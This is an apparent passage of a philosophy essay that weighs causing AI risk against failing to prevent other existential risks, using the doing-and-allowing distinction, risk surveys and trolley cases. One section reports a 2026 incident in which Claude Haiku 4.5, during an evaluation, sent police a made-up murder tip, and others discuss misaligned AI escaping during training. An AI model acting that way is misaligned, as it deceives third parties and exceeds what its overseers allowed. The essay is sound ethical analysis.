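# Causing AI risk versus failing to prevent other risks: the doing and allowing distinction

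## The choice between a new risk and the existing ones

Moral philosophers distinguish doing harm, which is causing it by one's own action, from allowing harm, which is failing to prevent a harm that one did not cause but could have prevented. Someone who poisons a well does harm, while a traveller who notices the poison and warns no one allows it. Most people would judge the poisoner more harshly even if the same number of villagers died either way, but philosophers disagree about whether that judgement is justified.

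The distinction bears on a common defence of building advanced AI, systems that would match or surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. Critics fear that such systems could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Defenders answer that war, disease and other threats already endanger humanity, and that advanced AI could remove more danger than it adds. Even if advanced AI would reduce the total danger, its developers would have caused the new danger, whereas they would merely have failed to prevent the old ones, and it is not obvious that comparing the two directly is fair.

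### The argument from competing risks

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that humanity has no safe option and must choose "between different risky trajectories". If it forgoes superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), about 170,000 people will continue to die every day, and some existential risk will remain, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. If it builds superintelligence, people will face new dangers, including misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. They will also gain a chance of curing disease and ageing, and help in avoiding wars and countering new bioweapons. Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation.

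Background risk is the danger people face if nobody builds advanced AI. AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Total risk is the chance of catastrophe from all causes under a given choice. The argument is that total risk is well above zero even without advanced AI, and that advanced AI might reduce the other dangers by more than the AI risk it adds, so building it may be right. This relies on a forecast that AI would reduce total risk. It also relies on a moral judgment that a lower total makes it right to build AI, which assumes that danger counts the same whoever causes it.

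The blogger Nicholas Decker makes the case more bluntly in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that everyone now alive will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, so extinction only makes those deaths happen together, and a substantial chance of it is worth accepting for the one plausible way to avoid dying at all. The argument depends heavily on whose interests count. Decker gives priority to the preferences of people alive now and treats never being born as no loss. Bostrom also considers only existing people, but he does so to keep the analysis manageable and leaves future generations for later work. Anyone who thinks humanity's survival matters will count extinction as a far greater loss than eight billion shortened lives.

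### Three kinds of background risk

Natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, are the best understood. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated the maximum natural risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If our species faced a constant extinction rate μ per year, its chance of surviving t years would be e^(−μt). At a rate of 6.9 in 100,000, or about 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. A less cautious cutoff, which rules out any rate that gives our survival less than a one-in-ten chance, lowers the bound to 1 in 87,000. Applying the same cutoff to the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers it to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three bounds are roughly 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

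Only survivors can do this calculation, so extinction rates might be high and we might have been lucky. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors reply that if rates were very high, the lucky species would mostly be ones that developed science quickly and so had a short history, whereas ours is long. When they modelled science as the product of one chance step, the upper limits on the extinction rate changed by less than a factor of two, however slow they made the step. The bias becomes severe only if science needs a long and nearly fixed stretch of time, which they find implausible.

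The method cannot estimate dangers that our ancestors did not face. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are dangers that other people create, and humanity has lived with them for decades at most, so the estimates rest on judgement. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, published his own in *The Precipice* (2020), as chances of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years. The reference page *Toby Ord* lists 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 6 for everything together. Without AI, the total is roughly 1 in 15, about half of it from engineered pandemics. Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". They also predate the current generation of AI systems,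 so they are best read as a record of his views in 2020.

Disease and ageing kill 170,000 people a day, or some 62 million a year. These deaths are not an existential catastrophe, since humanity carries on, but such a death is close to certain for each person, and Bostrom's argument gets most of its force from this. His simplest model compares never launching superintelligence with launching it at once. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below about 97%.

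Bostrom's result depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. When he instead assumes that a successful launch gives people 60 years rather than 40, the acceptable risk drops to about 33%. AI experts expect a smaller gain, at least this century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey of a standing panel from June and July 2026. The median expert put US life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. With a ten-year gain, Bostrom's formula gives an acceptable risk of 20%. The same experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. That difference is a large benefit by ordinary standards, but much smaller than the benefit of ending ageing.

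### How large the AI risk might be

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people answered a question about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. The people who run the AI companies also acknowledge the danger, so they could not claim that it took them by surprise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some of their statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

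*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated only the ones they knew about, by spreading 100 percentage points over five levels of severity for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

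The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if no new precautions were taken. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With precautions, the experts put both at 12%. Three other risks also stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

These figures are not comparable with Ord's because the threshold for "catastrophic" was much lower, for instance more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A bad enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anybody. The 18 figures also cannot be added together, because a single disaster could fall under several headings, and the experts were not asked how likely it was that at least one would occur. Some of the experts had volunteered, and volunteers may be more worried than other experts. The study is weak evidence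 about existential catastrophe, but better evidence that people who specialise in these risks expect serious trouble soon, with or without precautions.

The competing-risks argument requires estimates of AI risk and total risk in the same terms, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes close to providing them. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel about catastrophes in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. In the rapid scenario, where AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance that anything does. In the slow scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe. The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic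 risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

If 2% is 30% of the total risk in the slow world, that total is just under 7%. Medians do not combine exactly, so this is only a rough estimate, but it implies that rapid progress about doubles total risk and that the risk from everything other than AI is near 5% in both worlds. These experts do not seem to expect AI to make other disasters on this scale much rarer. This is evidence against the claim that AI lowers total risk, but it doesn't refute it, because the slow world still has AI and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity need not be existential.

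It is also unclear how far to trust anyone's estimates of these risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that subject experts often give much higher odds to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 participants from both groups made in a 2022 tournament, using 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were equally accurate overall. This result gives no reason to favour either group's estimates, and accuracy over three years is weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

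### An invented example in which AI lowers the total

If AI raises total risk, someone who cares only about catastrophes and someone who also cares about who causes them will both oppose building it. They can disagree only if AI lowers total risk. We will therefore grant the defender that it does, using invented numbers that are considerably more favorable to AI than the panel's forecasts. "Catastrophe" here means an existential catastrophe, so ordinary deaths don't count.

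| Cause of catastrophe this century (invented figures) | Without advanced AI | With advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | 0% | 8% |
| Everything else | 12% | 2% |
| Total risk | 12% | 10% |

If building AI led to ten catastrophes across a hundred worlds like this one, and not building it led to twelve, an objection to building it would need some basis other than the number of catastrophes.

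Suppose that building AI would lower the total risk of catastrophe this century from 12% to 10%. If the developers hold back, they cause none of the catastrophes that occur in twelve worlds out of a hundred. If they build, they help to end humanity or ruin its future in eight worlds out of a hundred. If the AI danger is unrelated to the other dangers, humanity would have come through the century safely in about seven of those eight worlds had nobody built AI. A defender of building can answer that the developers also save a larger number of worlds from war and plague. The objector can accept this and still hold that preventing one catastrophe does not simply cancel causing another. If harm that the developers cause weighs enough more than harm they fail to prevent, the 10% risk is worse than the 12% risk.

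Whether that objection is good depends on one's moral theory. Consequentialism is the view that only outcomes determine which act is right. A consequentialist who accepts the table's figures should build if there are no other effects to count and no better option. In practice she would have other effects to count, including longer lives, which favor building, and the interests of future generations, which could favor either choice. She would also consider building later, after safety research has lowered the 8% risk. (When Bostrom lets the launch date vary in his model, the best choice is often a delay, typically of less than ten years.) But she would give no extra weight to the fact that the developers would be causing that risk.

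Deontology is the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they produce the better outcome. Deontologists usually believe in constraints, which are moral rules against acts such as harming someone, even to prevent more harm. A constraint against killing forbids you to kill one innocent person even if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing two others. Someone who accepts this constraint can agree with every number in the table and still think that the developers must not build. But accepting it doesn't commit them to that conclusion, because exposing people to an 8% risk is not the same act as killing them, and a rule against killing may or may not also forbid imposing that risk.

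### Permissibility and responsibility

Whether developers may build advanced AI is a separate question from who is responsible for the results. A careful driver who hits a child running into the road did nothing wrong by driving, but people still expect her to stop and help, and her insurer to pay. Similarly, a consequentialist could approve of building AI at a total risk of 10% and still want developers to be liable for the 8%, because liability would give them a reason to reduce it. Someone who thinks building is wrong may put some of the blame on the governments that let it happen.

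The Delphi study offers limited evidence on responsibility. The experts typically gave developers of general-purpose AI 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility for addressing the risks. They gave 2 or 3 to the members of the public whom AI affects, although they rated this group, along with AI users, as the most vulnerable. The ratings concern who should deal with AI risk, so someone could give a developer 5 and still think it permissible for the developer to build AI. Saeri and colleagues also combined three things under "responsibility": an obligation to act, the ability to act, and causal influence over the harm. They did not ask about these separately, so a high score may mean that an actor would cause the harm or only that it is well placed to stop it. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high as the companies that would cause an AI catastrophe, although their own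 failure would mostly lie in not preventing it.

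## What separates causing harm from letting it happen

People who reject the competing-risks argument say that developers would cause the AI danger but merely fail to prevent the others. However, "causing" describes poisoning a well better than it describes what an AI company does. The company trains a model, sells access to it and perhaps publishes it for anyone to copy. The model may then do something that nobody at the company wanted, and it isn't obvious which of these steps, if any, count as causing the harm. Whether causing harm is worse than allowing it is a further question, and Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, doubts that we can answer it before we know what the distinction is.

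Someone does harm if her behavior is part of the process that produces it, and allows harm if something else produces it and she lets that process run. The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, traces the name to Warren Quinn. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone's behavior part of the process that produces a harm.

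Philosophers agree more about what the distinction is not than about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* separates it from several others that people often confuse with it. The distinction doesn't depend on intention. A driver who fatally hits someone without noticing has still killed him, while a man who watches a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune intends the death but only allows it. It doesn't depend on wrongness either, since killing in self-defense can be permissible and letting your own child starve is appalling. Nor does the harm have to be certain. A poisoner whose doses had a 20% chance of failing has still killed her victim if he dies, so an AI company could do harm, rather than merely allow it, even if the catastrophe it caused had been unlikely.

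The distinction also differs from the one between moving and keeping still. Philippa Foot, whose 1967 paper on abortion helped to start the modern debate, pointed out that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance spoils it rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. Conversely, Jonathan Bennett described a donor who telephones his lawyer to cancel a payment that would have fed a starving child. The donor has acted, but many people would say that he let the child die. Some philosophers dispute one or other of these classifications, but together the examples make it hard to equate doing harm with moving one's body.

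Asking what would have happened without the agent doesn't always separate causing harm from allowing it. The test works in simple cases. If you hold a swimmer's head under water, he would have lived without you, whereas a drowning man you fail to rescue would have died anyway. But it fails in Frances Howard-Snyder's example of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death while his colleague Hans stands ready to do the same if Franz stays at home. The prisoner would have died without Franz, yet Franz killed him. Likewise, an AI company can't show that it merely allowed a catastrophe by showing that a competitor would have caused an identical one.

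### Four accounts of where the line falls

Foot looks at the sequence of events that ends in the harm. A person does harm if they start the sequence or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They merely allow harm if they remove a barrier that would have stopped the sequence, which Foot calls enabling, or fail to put one in its way.

Jeff McMahan's case of the burning building is difficult for Foot's account. A man jumps from the building towards a net that a firefighter has put up, and the man's enemy snatches the net away. The man was already falling and the enemy only removed a barrier, so on Foot's account the enemy allowed the death, but most people would say the enemy killed him. Samuel Rickless defends the account by arguing that the enemy's malice misleads us. If a passer-by moved the net to catch five other people instead, we would be more inclined to say she had let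 the first man die.

Rickless may be right about the net, but removing barriers is more common than it looks. Jonathan Schaffer observes that the trigger in many guns essentially works by removing a barrier, and nobody thinks a gunman merely allows his victim to die. A defender of Foot can reply that the victim faced no threat until the gunman pulled the trigger, so the gunman started the sequence. Rickless says something similar about a hangman who opens a trapdoor. That reply seems reasonable, but it makes the account depend on when a threat begins, which will matter for AI.

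Bennett instead counts the ways you could have behaved at the time. If most of them would have avoided the harm, your behavior was positively relevant to it, which corresponds roughly to doing. If most of them would have led to the harm anyway, your behavior was negatively relevant, which corresponds roughly to allowing. If you pour salt on a slug and it dies, almost anything else you might have done would have spared it. If you leave the slug in the path of a car, almost anything else you might have done, such as whistling or going home, would have left it there too.

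Quinn objects with a case in which a motion detector is wired to a bomb that will kill Bill if Henry moves. Henry waves his arm. Nearly everything he could have done would have killed Bill, so by Bennett's count he merely allowed the death, although he plainly set off the bomb. Bennett replies that our intuitions come from ordinary life, where keeping still is rarely the only way to bring something about, and so we wrongly treat stillness as allowing and movement as doing. He gives a good example of killing by keeping still, in which a man finds himself sitting on someone's chest and stays there while the other suffocates. But this example doesn't make it easier to believe that Henry merely allowed Bill to die by waving his arm.

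Quinn holds that whether you did harm or allowed it depends on your most direct contribution to it. You did harm if that contribution was an action, and allowed it if it was a failure to act. The action can also be that of an object you are using, such as a vehicle. Suppose you are on a train to rescue five people and see a man trapped on the line ahead. You could pull the cord to stop the train, but then you would reach the five too late. If you leave the cord alone because you want the train to reach them, Quinn holds that the train's action counts as yours and that you kill the man. If you left it alone for some unrelated reason, and would not have minded someone else stopping the train, you would only have let him die.

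On one view, an object's action counts as yours if you control the object and intend what it does. Woollard's paper on driverless cars, *The New Trolley Problem*, argues that this combination is neither sufficient nor necessary. Suppose a log is rolling towards your enemy, and you could stop it with a large stone but don't because you want him hurt. You have control and intention, but you still only allow the harm. Conversely, a driver who is too frightened to swerve when her car skids towards a pedestrian doesn't intend to hit him. We would still say she ran him over, because we treat the car almost as an extension of her body.

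Woollard's account develops Foot's idea of a sequence. She imagines Bob, who has been bitten by a snake and will die unless he reaches the hospital quickly. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob pushes it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped below. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob declines to drive his car into its path. Victor dies in both versions, and Bob could have saved him only by giving up his own life, but Bob seems to do harm only in the first.

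On her account, doing harm requires an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts from the agent's behavior to the victim. A substantial fact is suited to being part of a sequence of events rather than a background condition for it. Most substantial facts are positive, such as the facts that Bob pushes the boulder, that it rolls, and that it hits Victor. In the second version, Bob is connected to the death only by the fact that his car was not in the way, which is a negative fact about something he owns. Negative facts can also be substantial if they go against what everybody takes for granted or if the missing barrier belonged to the victim. The first exception would explain Foot's absent actor.

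Woollard's account handles the burning building case more easily than Foot's. The firefighter had set up the net for the falling man's use, so taking it away counts as doing harm. In a contrasting case from McMahan, a man learns that his accountant is about to give away a tenth of his income by mistake, and calls to stop him. The money would have saved lives in a poor village, but it belonged to the caller, so he only allows the deaths. These verdicts are plausible, but to reach them we need to know who owns what and what people take for granted. The book review *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* criticizes this reliance on normal presuppositions and argues that Woollard's account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm.

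### Enabling harm and redirecting a threat

Foot's notion of enabling covers removing a barrier to any threat, including a fall. A kind of enabling that matters more for AI involves a second person. Someone who gives a murderer a gun has acted, and the death depends on that act, but the murderer chose to shoot. Many people would place the supplier between the murderer and a bystander who did nothing.

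Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling harm as its own category, in which someone does something relevant to the harm but no complete causal process connects her action to it. They argue that people should sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. In experiments, Barry and two colleagues found that people treat removing a barrier as different from both doing and allowing. Matthew Hanser agrees that it is a separate category, but he thinks that preventing someone from being saved is no worse than allowing harm unless the victim needed something that did not belong to the agent. The gun supplier fits Barry and Øverland's definition only if the murderer's decision interrupts the causal process, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

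Redirecting a threat raises a different problem. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway trolley who can either run over five people or steer onto a side track and run over one. Since the driver kills somebody either way, it is easy to say he should kill fewer. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced him with a bystander who can pull a lever to divert the trolley. The bystander would kill one person by pulling the lever, but would merely allow five deaths by doing nothing. Most people think she may pull it, but think it wrong to push a heavy man off a bridge to stop the trolley with his body.

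One explanation is that the bystander creates no new danger and only moves an existing one to where it will kill fewer people. Redirecting a threat still differs from letting it continue. Frances Kamm imagines a case with five people on each track. If redirecting were no different from doing nothing, the bystander could choose either, but it seems clear that she must leave the lever alone. The bystander who kills one person also does harm, and if she is justified, it is because she saves more people in a particular way.

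Thomson, who devised the bystander case, later decided that the bystander should not pull the lever. She asked readers to imagine that they could also send the trolley down a third track, where they themselves are standing. Few would do so, and Thomson argued that someone unwilling to sacrifice themselves has no right to sacrifice a stranger, just as you may not steal a wallet to give to charity. William Fitzpatrick replied that morality can't demand such extreme self-sacrifice, and that someone who is not prepared to die still has strong reasons to reduce the number of deaths. So even if building AI were a kind of redirecting, its defenders would be relying on a permission that Thomson came to reject.

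### From training a model to leaving it running

The accounts of Foot, Bennett and Quinn have fairly clear implications for most of what AI companies do, although none of the three wrote about such companies. Suppose a company trains a model that later causes a catastrophe by pursuing goals of its own. Leave aside for now whether the model's choices make a difference.

Training produces the model by adjusting it over a very large number of examples and tasks. If the model breaks out of the company's computers during training, the company has started the harmful sequence in Foot's sense. The company's most direct contribution was an action, as Quinn requires, and a chain of positive facts leads from its work to the victims, as Woollard requires. Bennett's test would usually also count this as causing harm, because very few of the things a company could do with its staff and chips would produce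 such a model. If the model stays on a secure server and harms nobody, the company has only made something dangerous, like someone who mixes a poison and locks it in a cupboard.

Bennett's test gives a different result if a rival was about to produce an equally dangerous model. Most of what the company could have done would then have ended in the same catastrophe, so the test would imply that the company merely allowed it. Howard-Snyder raised this problem with an assassin who shoots his victim while a second assassin waits to fire if he hesitates. On Bennett's test, the first assassin may only allow the death, which is very hard to accept. This seems a better reason to doubt the test than to excuse the company.

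Deploying a model means making it available for people to use, usually on the company's own computers. If the deployed model causes a catastrophe by itself, deploying it is like poisoning a well. If a customer uses the model to design a biological weapon, the company seems more like someone who supplies a gun. Unlike most suppliers, however, the company takes part in each use, because its computers run the model, and it can refuse requests, watch for misuse or close the account. Failing to do so would normally count as allowing the misuse, in addition to whatever the company did by supplying the model.

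Woollard's account suggests that this could change. She argues that how the distinction applies to driverless cars depends partly on what people expect of their makers as a condition of letting the cars onto the road. If everybody took it for granted that AI companies test models for dangerous abilities before release, a company that skipped the tests might resemble the actor who fails to turn up, and the missing tests would then be part of what caused the harm. A change in other people's expectations could therefore make the company count as doing harm rather than allowing it, and readers will disagree about whether this is a strength of the account.

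Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, allows anyone to copy the model, run it and remove its safeguards. The company is then further from any particular misuse than if it had hosted the model, because someone else obtains the copy, removes the safeguards and decides how to use it. In that respect, the company enables the harm. But if the model is dangerous whoever runs it, publication also starts the harmful sequence, potentially in thousands of places. The company can't defend itself by saying that it had no control over the copies, because it gave up that control by publishing the weights.

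A hosted model needs electricity, servers and staff, so leaving it running is less passive than it may seem beside the other steps. A company that keeps supplying these resources after it learns of a danger sustains the sequence in Foot's sense, and so does harm. Quinn's view is less clear, because the company's most direct contribution might be its failure to switch the model off. He would then ask whether the model is acting for the company as the train acts for its passenger. The passenger wants the movement that crushes the man on the line, but the company wants the model to serve customers and does not want it to attack a power grid, so Quinn's argument about the train may not cover the attack.

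Published weights are a different case, because the copies run without the company's help. Philosophers call a similar situation "letting oneself do harm." A woman poisons a man's teapot in the morning, then changes her mind, and can still warn him before he drinks the tea in the afternoon. If she says nothing, she doesn't poison him a second time, but she is more than a bystander.

Jason Hanna uses two comparisons to show that someone who has poisoned a pot, and can still warn the people about to drink from it, is in a position between doing harm and allowing it. If she must choose between warning her one victim and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems she has to warn her victim, although an ordinary bystander should save the five. Yet if five people are about to drink from the pot and she could warn them only by driving over and killing an unconscious man in the road, she may not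 do it. If keeping silent were as bad as killing the five, we would expect her to be allowed to kill one person to avoid it. Unruh considers whether to class such cases as doing, allowing, or a third category she calls "dallowing".

If Hanna's judgments are right, a company that has released something dangerous must prioritize limiting that danger, even over preventing somewhat larger harms from other sources. It could not excuse neglecting the danger by saying that its researchers were working on vaccines against an engineered pandemic, which would be worse.

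### Whether the AI's own choices make the developer an enabler

The argument so far assumes that a model passes harm along the way a boulder does. But AI systems choose among many possible actions, sometimes in ways that surprise their developers. If the murderer's choice makes the gun supplier an enabler, perhaps the AI's choice does the same for the developer.

A small incident from 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate causing harm from letting it happen. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages, and on July 18 the model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting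 a sensitive form among several kinds of unintended behavior. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions".

One could say that Anthropic gave the police false information, because it built the model, gave it the task and connected it to real websites, and no other person made a decision between those steps and the tip. One could also say that Anthropic only made this possible, because nobody asked for a false witness statement, and the model picked the task, wrote the message and sent it. The first answer seems better to me only if the model's choice does not break the causal chain between Anthropic and the tip, so much depends on what kind of agent the model is.

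Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Brian Talbot, whose work Woollard discusses, see autonomous machines as more like earthquakes than people. On their view, an agent must act for reasons, which requires beliefs and desires. These require consciousness, which machines lack, at least for now. If that is right, there is no second agent for the developer to enable. They find it hard to see how designing and releasing a machine that will kill someone could be less wrong than killing her yourself. But their example is a machine built to kill, and it is less clear what they would say about a developer who merely failed to prevent a machine from killing.

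Christian List takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that designers could build machines that make moral judgments and are responsible for them. He compares AI systems to corporations, which we hold responsible even though they aren't conscious. A sufficiently advanced AI might then be like the murderer, and its developer like the gun supplier. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders also call some machines moral agents, but they mean only that the machines' actions have effects we care about, which isn't enough to shift responsibility away from the developer.

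Even if List is right, it doesn't follow that the developer only enables. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) consider the general claim that you do no harm if the causal chain passes through other people's voluntary acts, and find it implausible on reflection. AI also differs from the gun case. A gun supplier does not give his customer the desire to kill, whereas an AI developer shapes the dispositions from which the model's choices come, though imperfectly and with some dispositions it did not want. This connects the developer to the model's choice as well as to the means of carrying it out.

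Control matters too. Sven Nyholm suggests that if people can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, we should see it as working under their supervision and hold them responsible much as we would the leader of a team. This fits the police tip well but an existential catastrophe less well, because the AI that people fear most is one that nobody can switch off. Still, it would be odd if building something they could not control meant that developers had only enabled harm rather than done it, since they controlled whether to launch it.

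Woollard thinks our existing concepts may not settle who counts as doing what a driverless car does, and that we may have to agree on conventions, as we have for ordinary cars. But she rejects the view that rules against doing harm don't apply to machines at all. If a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital and a pedestrian is trapped in the road, the car must stop, just as a human driver would have to, because the pedestrian's body belongs to him whether a person or a program is steering. The same reasoning applies to people whom a more powerful AI might harm, and it gives us a reason to settle doubtful cases so that someone is answerable to them.

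The most defensible position is that developers do harm when a model they built and launched causes it without anyone else's misuse. They come closer to enabling harm when a user directs the model to cause it, or when someone alters a published copy of the model. If a future AI were responsible for its actions, it might also be doing harm in the first kind of case, but the developer could still be doing it too, because two agents can both do the same harm.

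### Whether building AI moves a danger or adds one

The defender of AI may accept all this and still appeal to the trolley problem. Humanity already faces war, pandemics and disease, and the developer, like the bystander who diverts the trolley, acts so that fewer people die. In the invented example, building AI cuts non-AI risk from 12% to 2% and adds an AI risk of 8%, so the defender can naturally describe most of the old danger as having moved onto a different track.

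That description is misleading. When the bystander pulls the lever, the trolley that would have killed five people kills one, and if there were no trolley, pulling the lever would hurt nobody. A dangerous AI would remain dangerous even if war and disease disappeared. It is a second threat that may also stop the first, such as an engineered virus, but it does not redirect the virus from one population to another.

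A closer comparison is another of Foot's cases, which MacAskill and Mogensen retell. You are driving along a narrow path to rescue five people from the incoming tide, and you can reach them in time only by running over someone on the path. Most people think you must not. The rescue is your reason for driving, but the danger to the person on the path comes from your jeep and doesn't depend on the tide. Building AI to reduce background risk has the same structure, except that the harm is uncertain and the people whom the AI endangers are largely the people it might save. Those differences could make building AI much easier to justify than running someone over. Surgery on Bostrom's heart patient also creates a new danger, such as a fatal bleed, rather than redirecting the heart disease, and surgeons may still operate.

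The comparison with redirecting works better for a developer who faces an AI danger that already exists. Suppose other companies are about to release a dangerous system, and a more careful company can change how that system behaves or where it is used. The careful company would be redirecting a threat that others had set in motion, much as the bystander does. If it instead builds a separate system, hoping to release it first, it adds a new threat, even if its system turns out to be safer.

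## Why causing harm might be worse, and the case against

Causing an AI catastrophe differs from failing to prevent deaths from war, plague and ageing, but the difference counts against building AI only if doing harm is worse than allowing it. Most people feel that it is. Foot points out in *Killing and Letting Die* that we think murdering someone for the price of a winter coat is worse than keeping the same money instead of giving it to Oxfam. But she concedes that calling this an ultimate moral fact satisfies nobody, so anyone who relies on the difference has to explain why doing harm is worse.

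### Authority over one's own life

Foot explains the difference by saying that people have two sorts of rights. A right to non-interference obliges others to leave you alone, and a right to goods or services obliges them to give you something. An emergency can override either, as when people destroy a house to stop a fire from spreading. But interfering with someone usually needs a stronger justification than withholding help. Killing a man interferes with him, while failing to save him usually doesn't. Foot's account fits common opinion well, but it doesn't explain why rights against interference should be stronger.

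Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argues that harming someone must be harder to justify than letting harm befall him, because people's bodies are their own. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose. When they could not kill him, it would be because his loss would outweigh their gain, and his refusal would have made no difference. He would therefore have no real say over what happened to his body. Quinn holds that something belongs to a person only if that person's say over it can override the greater needs of others. Without that say, a man's body would belong to the community, to use as best served everyone.

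On this reasoning, a company that endangers everyone whenever it estimates a net gain treats other people's lives as common property. However, Quinn's right is not to be harmed against one's will, so it would not protect someone who wanted AI and accepted the danger. It would seem to protect someone who refused, even if the company could show that she was likely to benefit.

Frances Howard-Snyder, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that Quinn hasn't shown why the protection should take this form. Morality could instead give rights concerning the upper half of the body priority over those concerning the lower half. That rule would be arbitrary, but it would still give people some say that the greater good could not override.

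Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to fill this gap by asking what it takes for something to belong to someone. She borrows two rights from the legal theory of ownership. The first is the right to exclude others. If a car is yours, other people may not take it apart without your permission. This right gives you authority only over people, not the weather, so a stranger who keeps his spare umbrella while you get soaked in a storm has not infringed your authority over your body. The second is the right to use what is yours. A car doesn't really belong to you if you must hand it over whenever somebody else could do more good with it.

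Each right protects against a different kind of imposition. A driver who runs over a pedestrian imposes on him causally, because a chain of events leads from her driving to his body. A rule that required her to crash into a tree to save him from some other danger would impose on her normatively, because his needs would dictate what she did with her own car and body. Since doing harm imposes causally on the victim, and a duty to prevent harm imposes normatively on whoever has it, people have both protections only if morality restricts doing harm and leaves them some freedom to allow it. The doctrine of doing and allowing does both. Woollard concludes that anyone who rejects the doctrine must say that nothing genuinely belongs to anybody, not even their own body.

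This is a good answer to Howard-Snyder, since dividing the body in half would not give people either protection in full. But a critic can ask whether people's bodies belong to them in such a strong sense. Woollard considers a substitute, "belonging*," which would be like belonging but neutral between doing and allowing. Your needs might then carry extra weight when your body was at stake, whether the threat came from a person or a boulder. She replies that only the two protections together properly recognize people's relationship to their bodies. That will persuade readers who already share her idea of belonging, but a consequentialist may be content with the substitute.

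Woollard's argument also supports only a limited restriction. She accepts that you may have to drive a heart attack victim to the hospital even if it ruins your car, and that a council may dig up your garden to reach the pipes. But she insists that the protection must hold in emergencies, because authority that disappears when something important is at stake is closer to "lip service than genuine belonging". In her main example, Bob may not push a boulder onto Victor even to save his own life. She doesn't say how much good would override the protection, so a developer who expects AI to save billions of lives could accept her whole argument and claim to be an exception.

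Frances Kamm gives a different reason, which applies quite directly to AI. Someone you let die loses only life he would have had with your help, whereas someone you kill usually loses life he would have had without you. A person who dies of old age because nobody built AI loses years only AI could have given her, while a person whom AI kills may lose years she was going to have anyway. In the invented example where building AI lowers total risk from 12% to 10%, AI causes the catastrophe in eight of every hundred worlds. In about seven of those eight, the victims lose years they would have had without AI.

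### Acts that harm some people and save others

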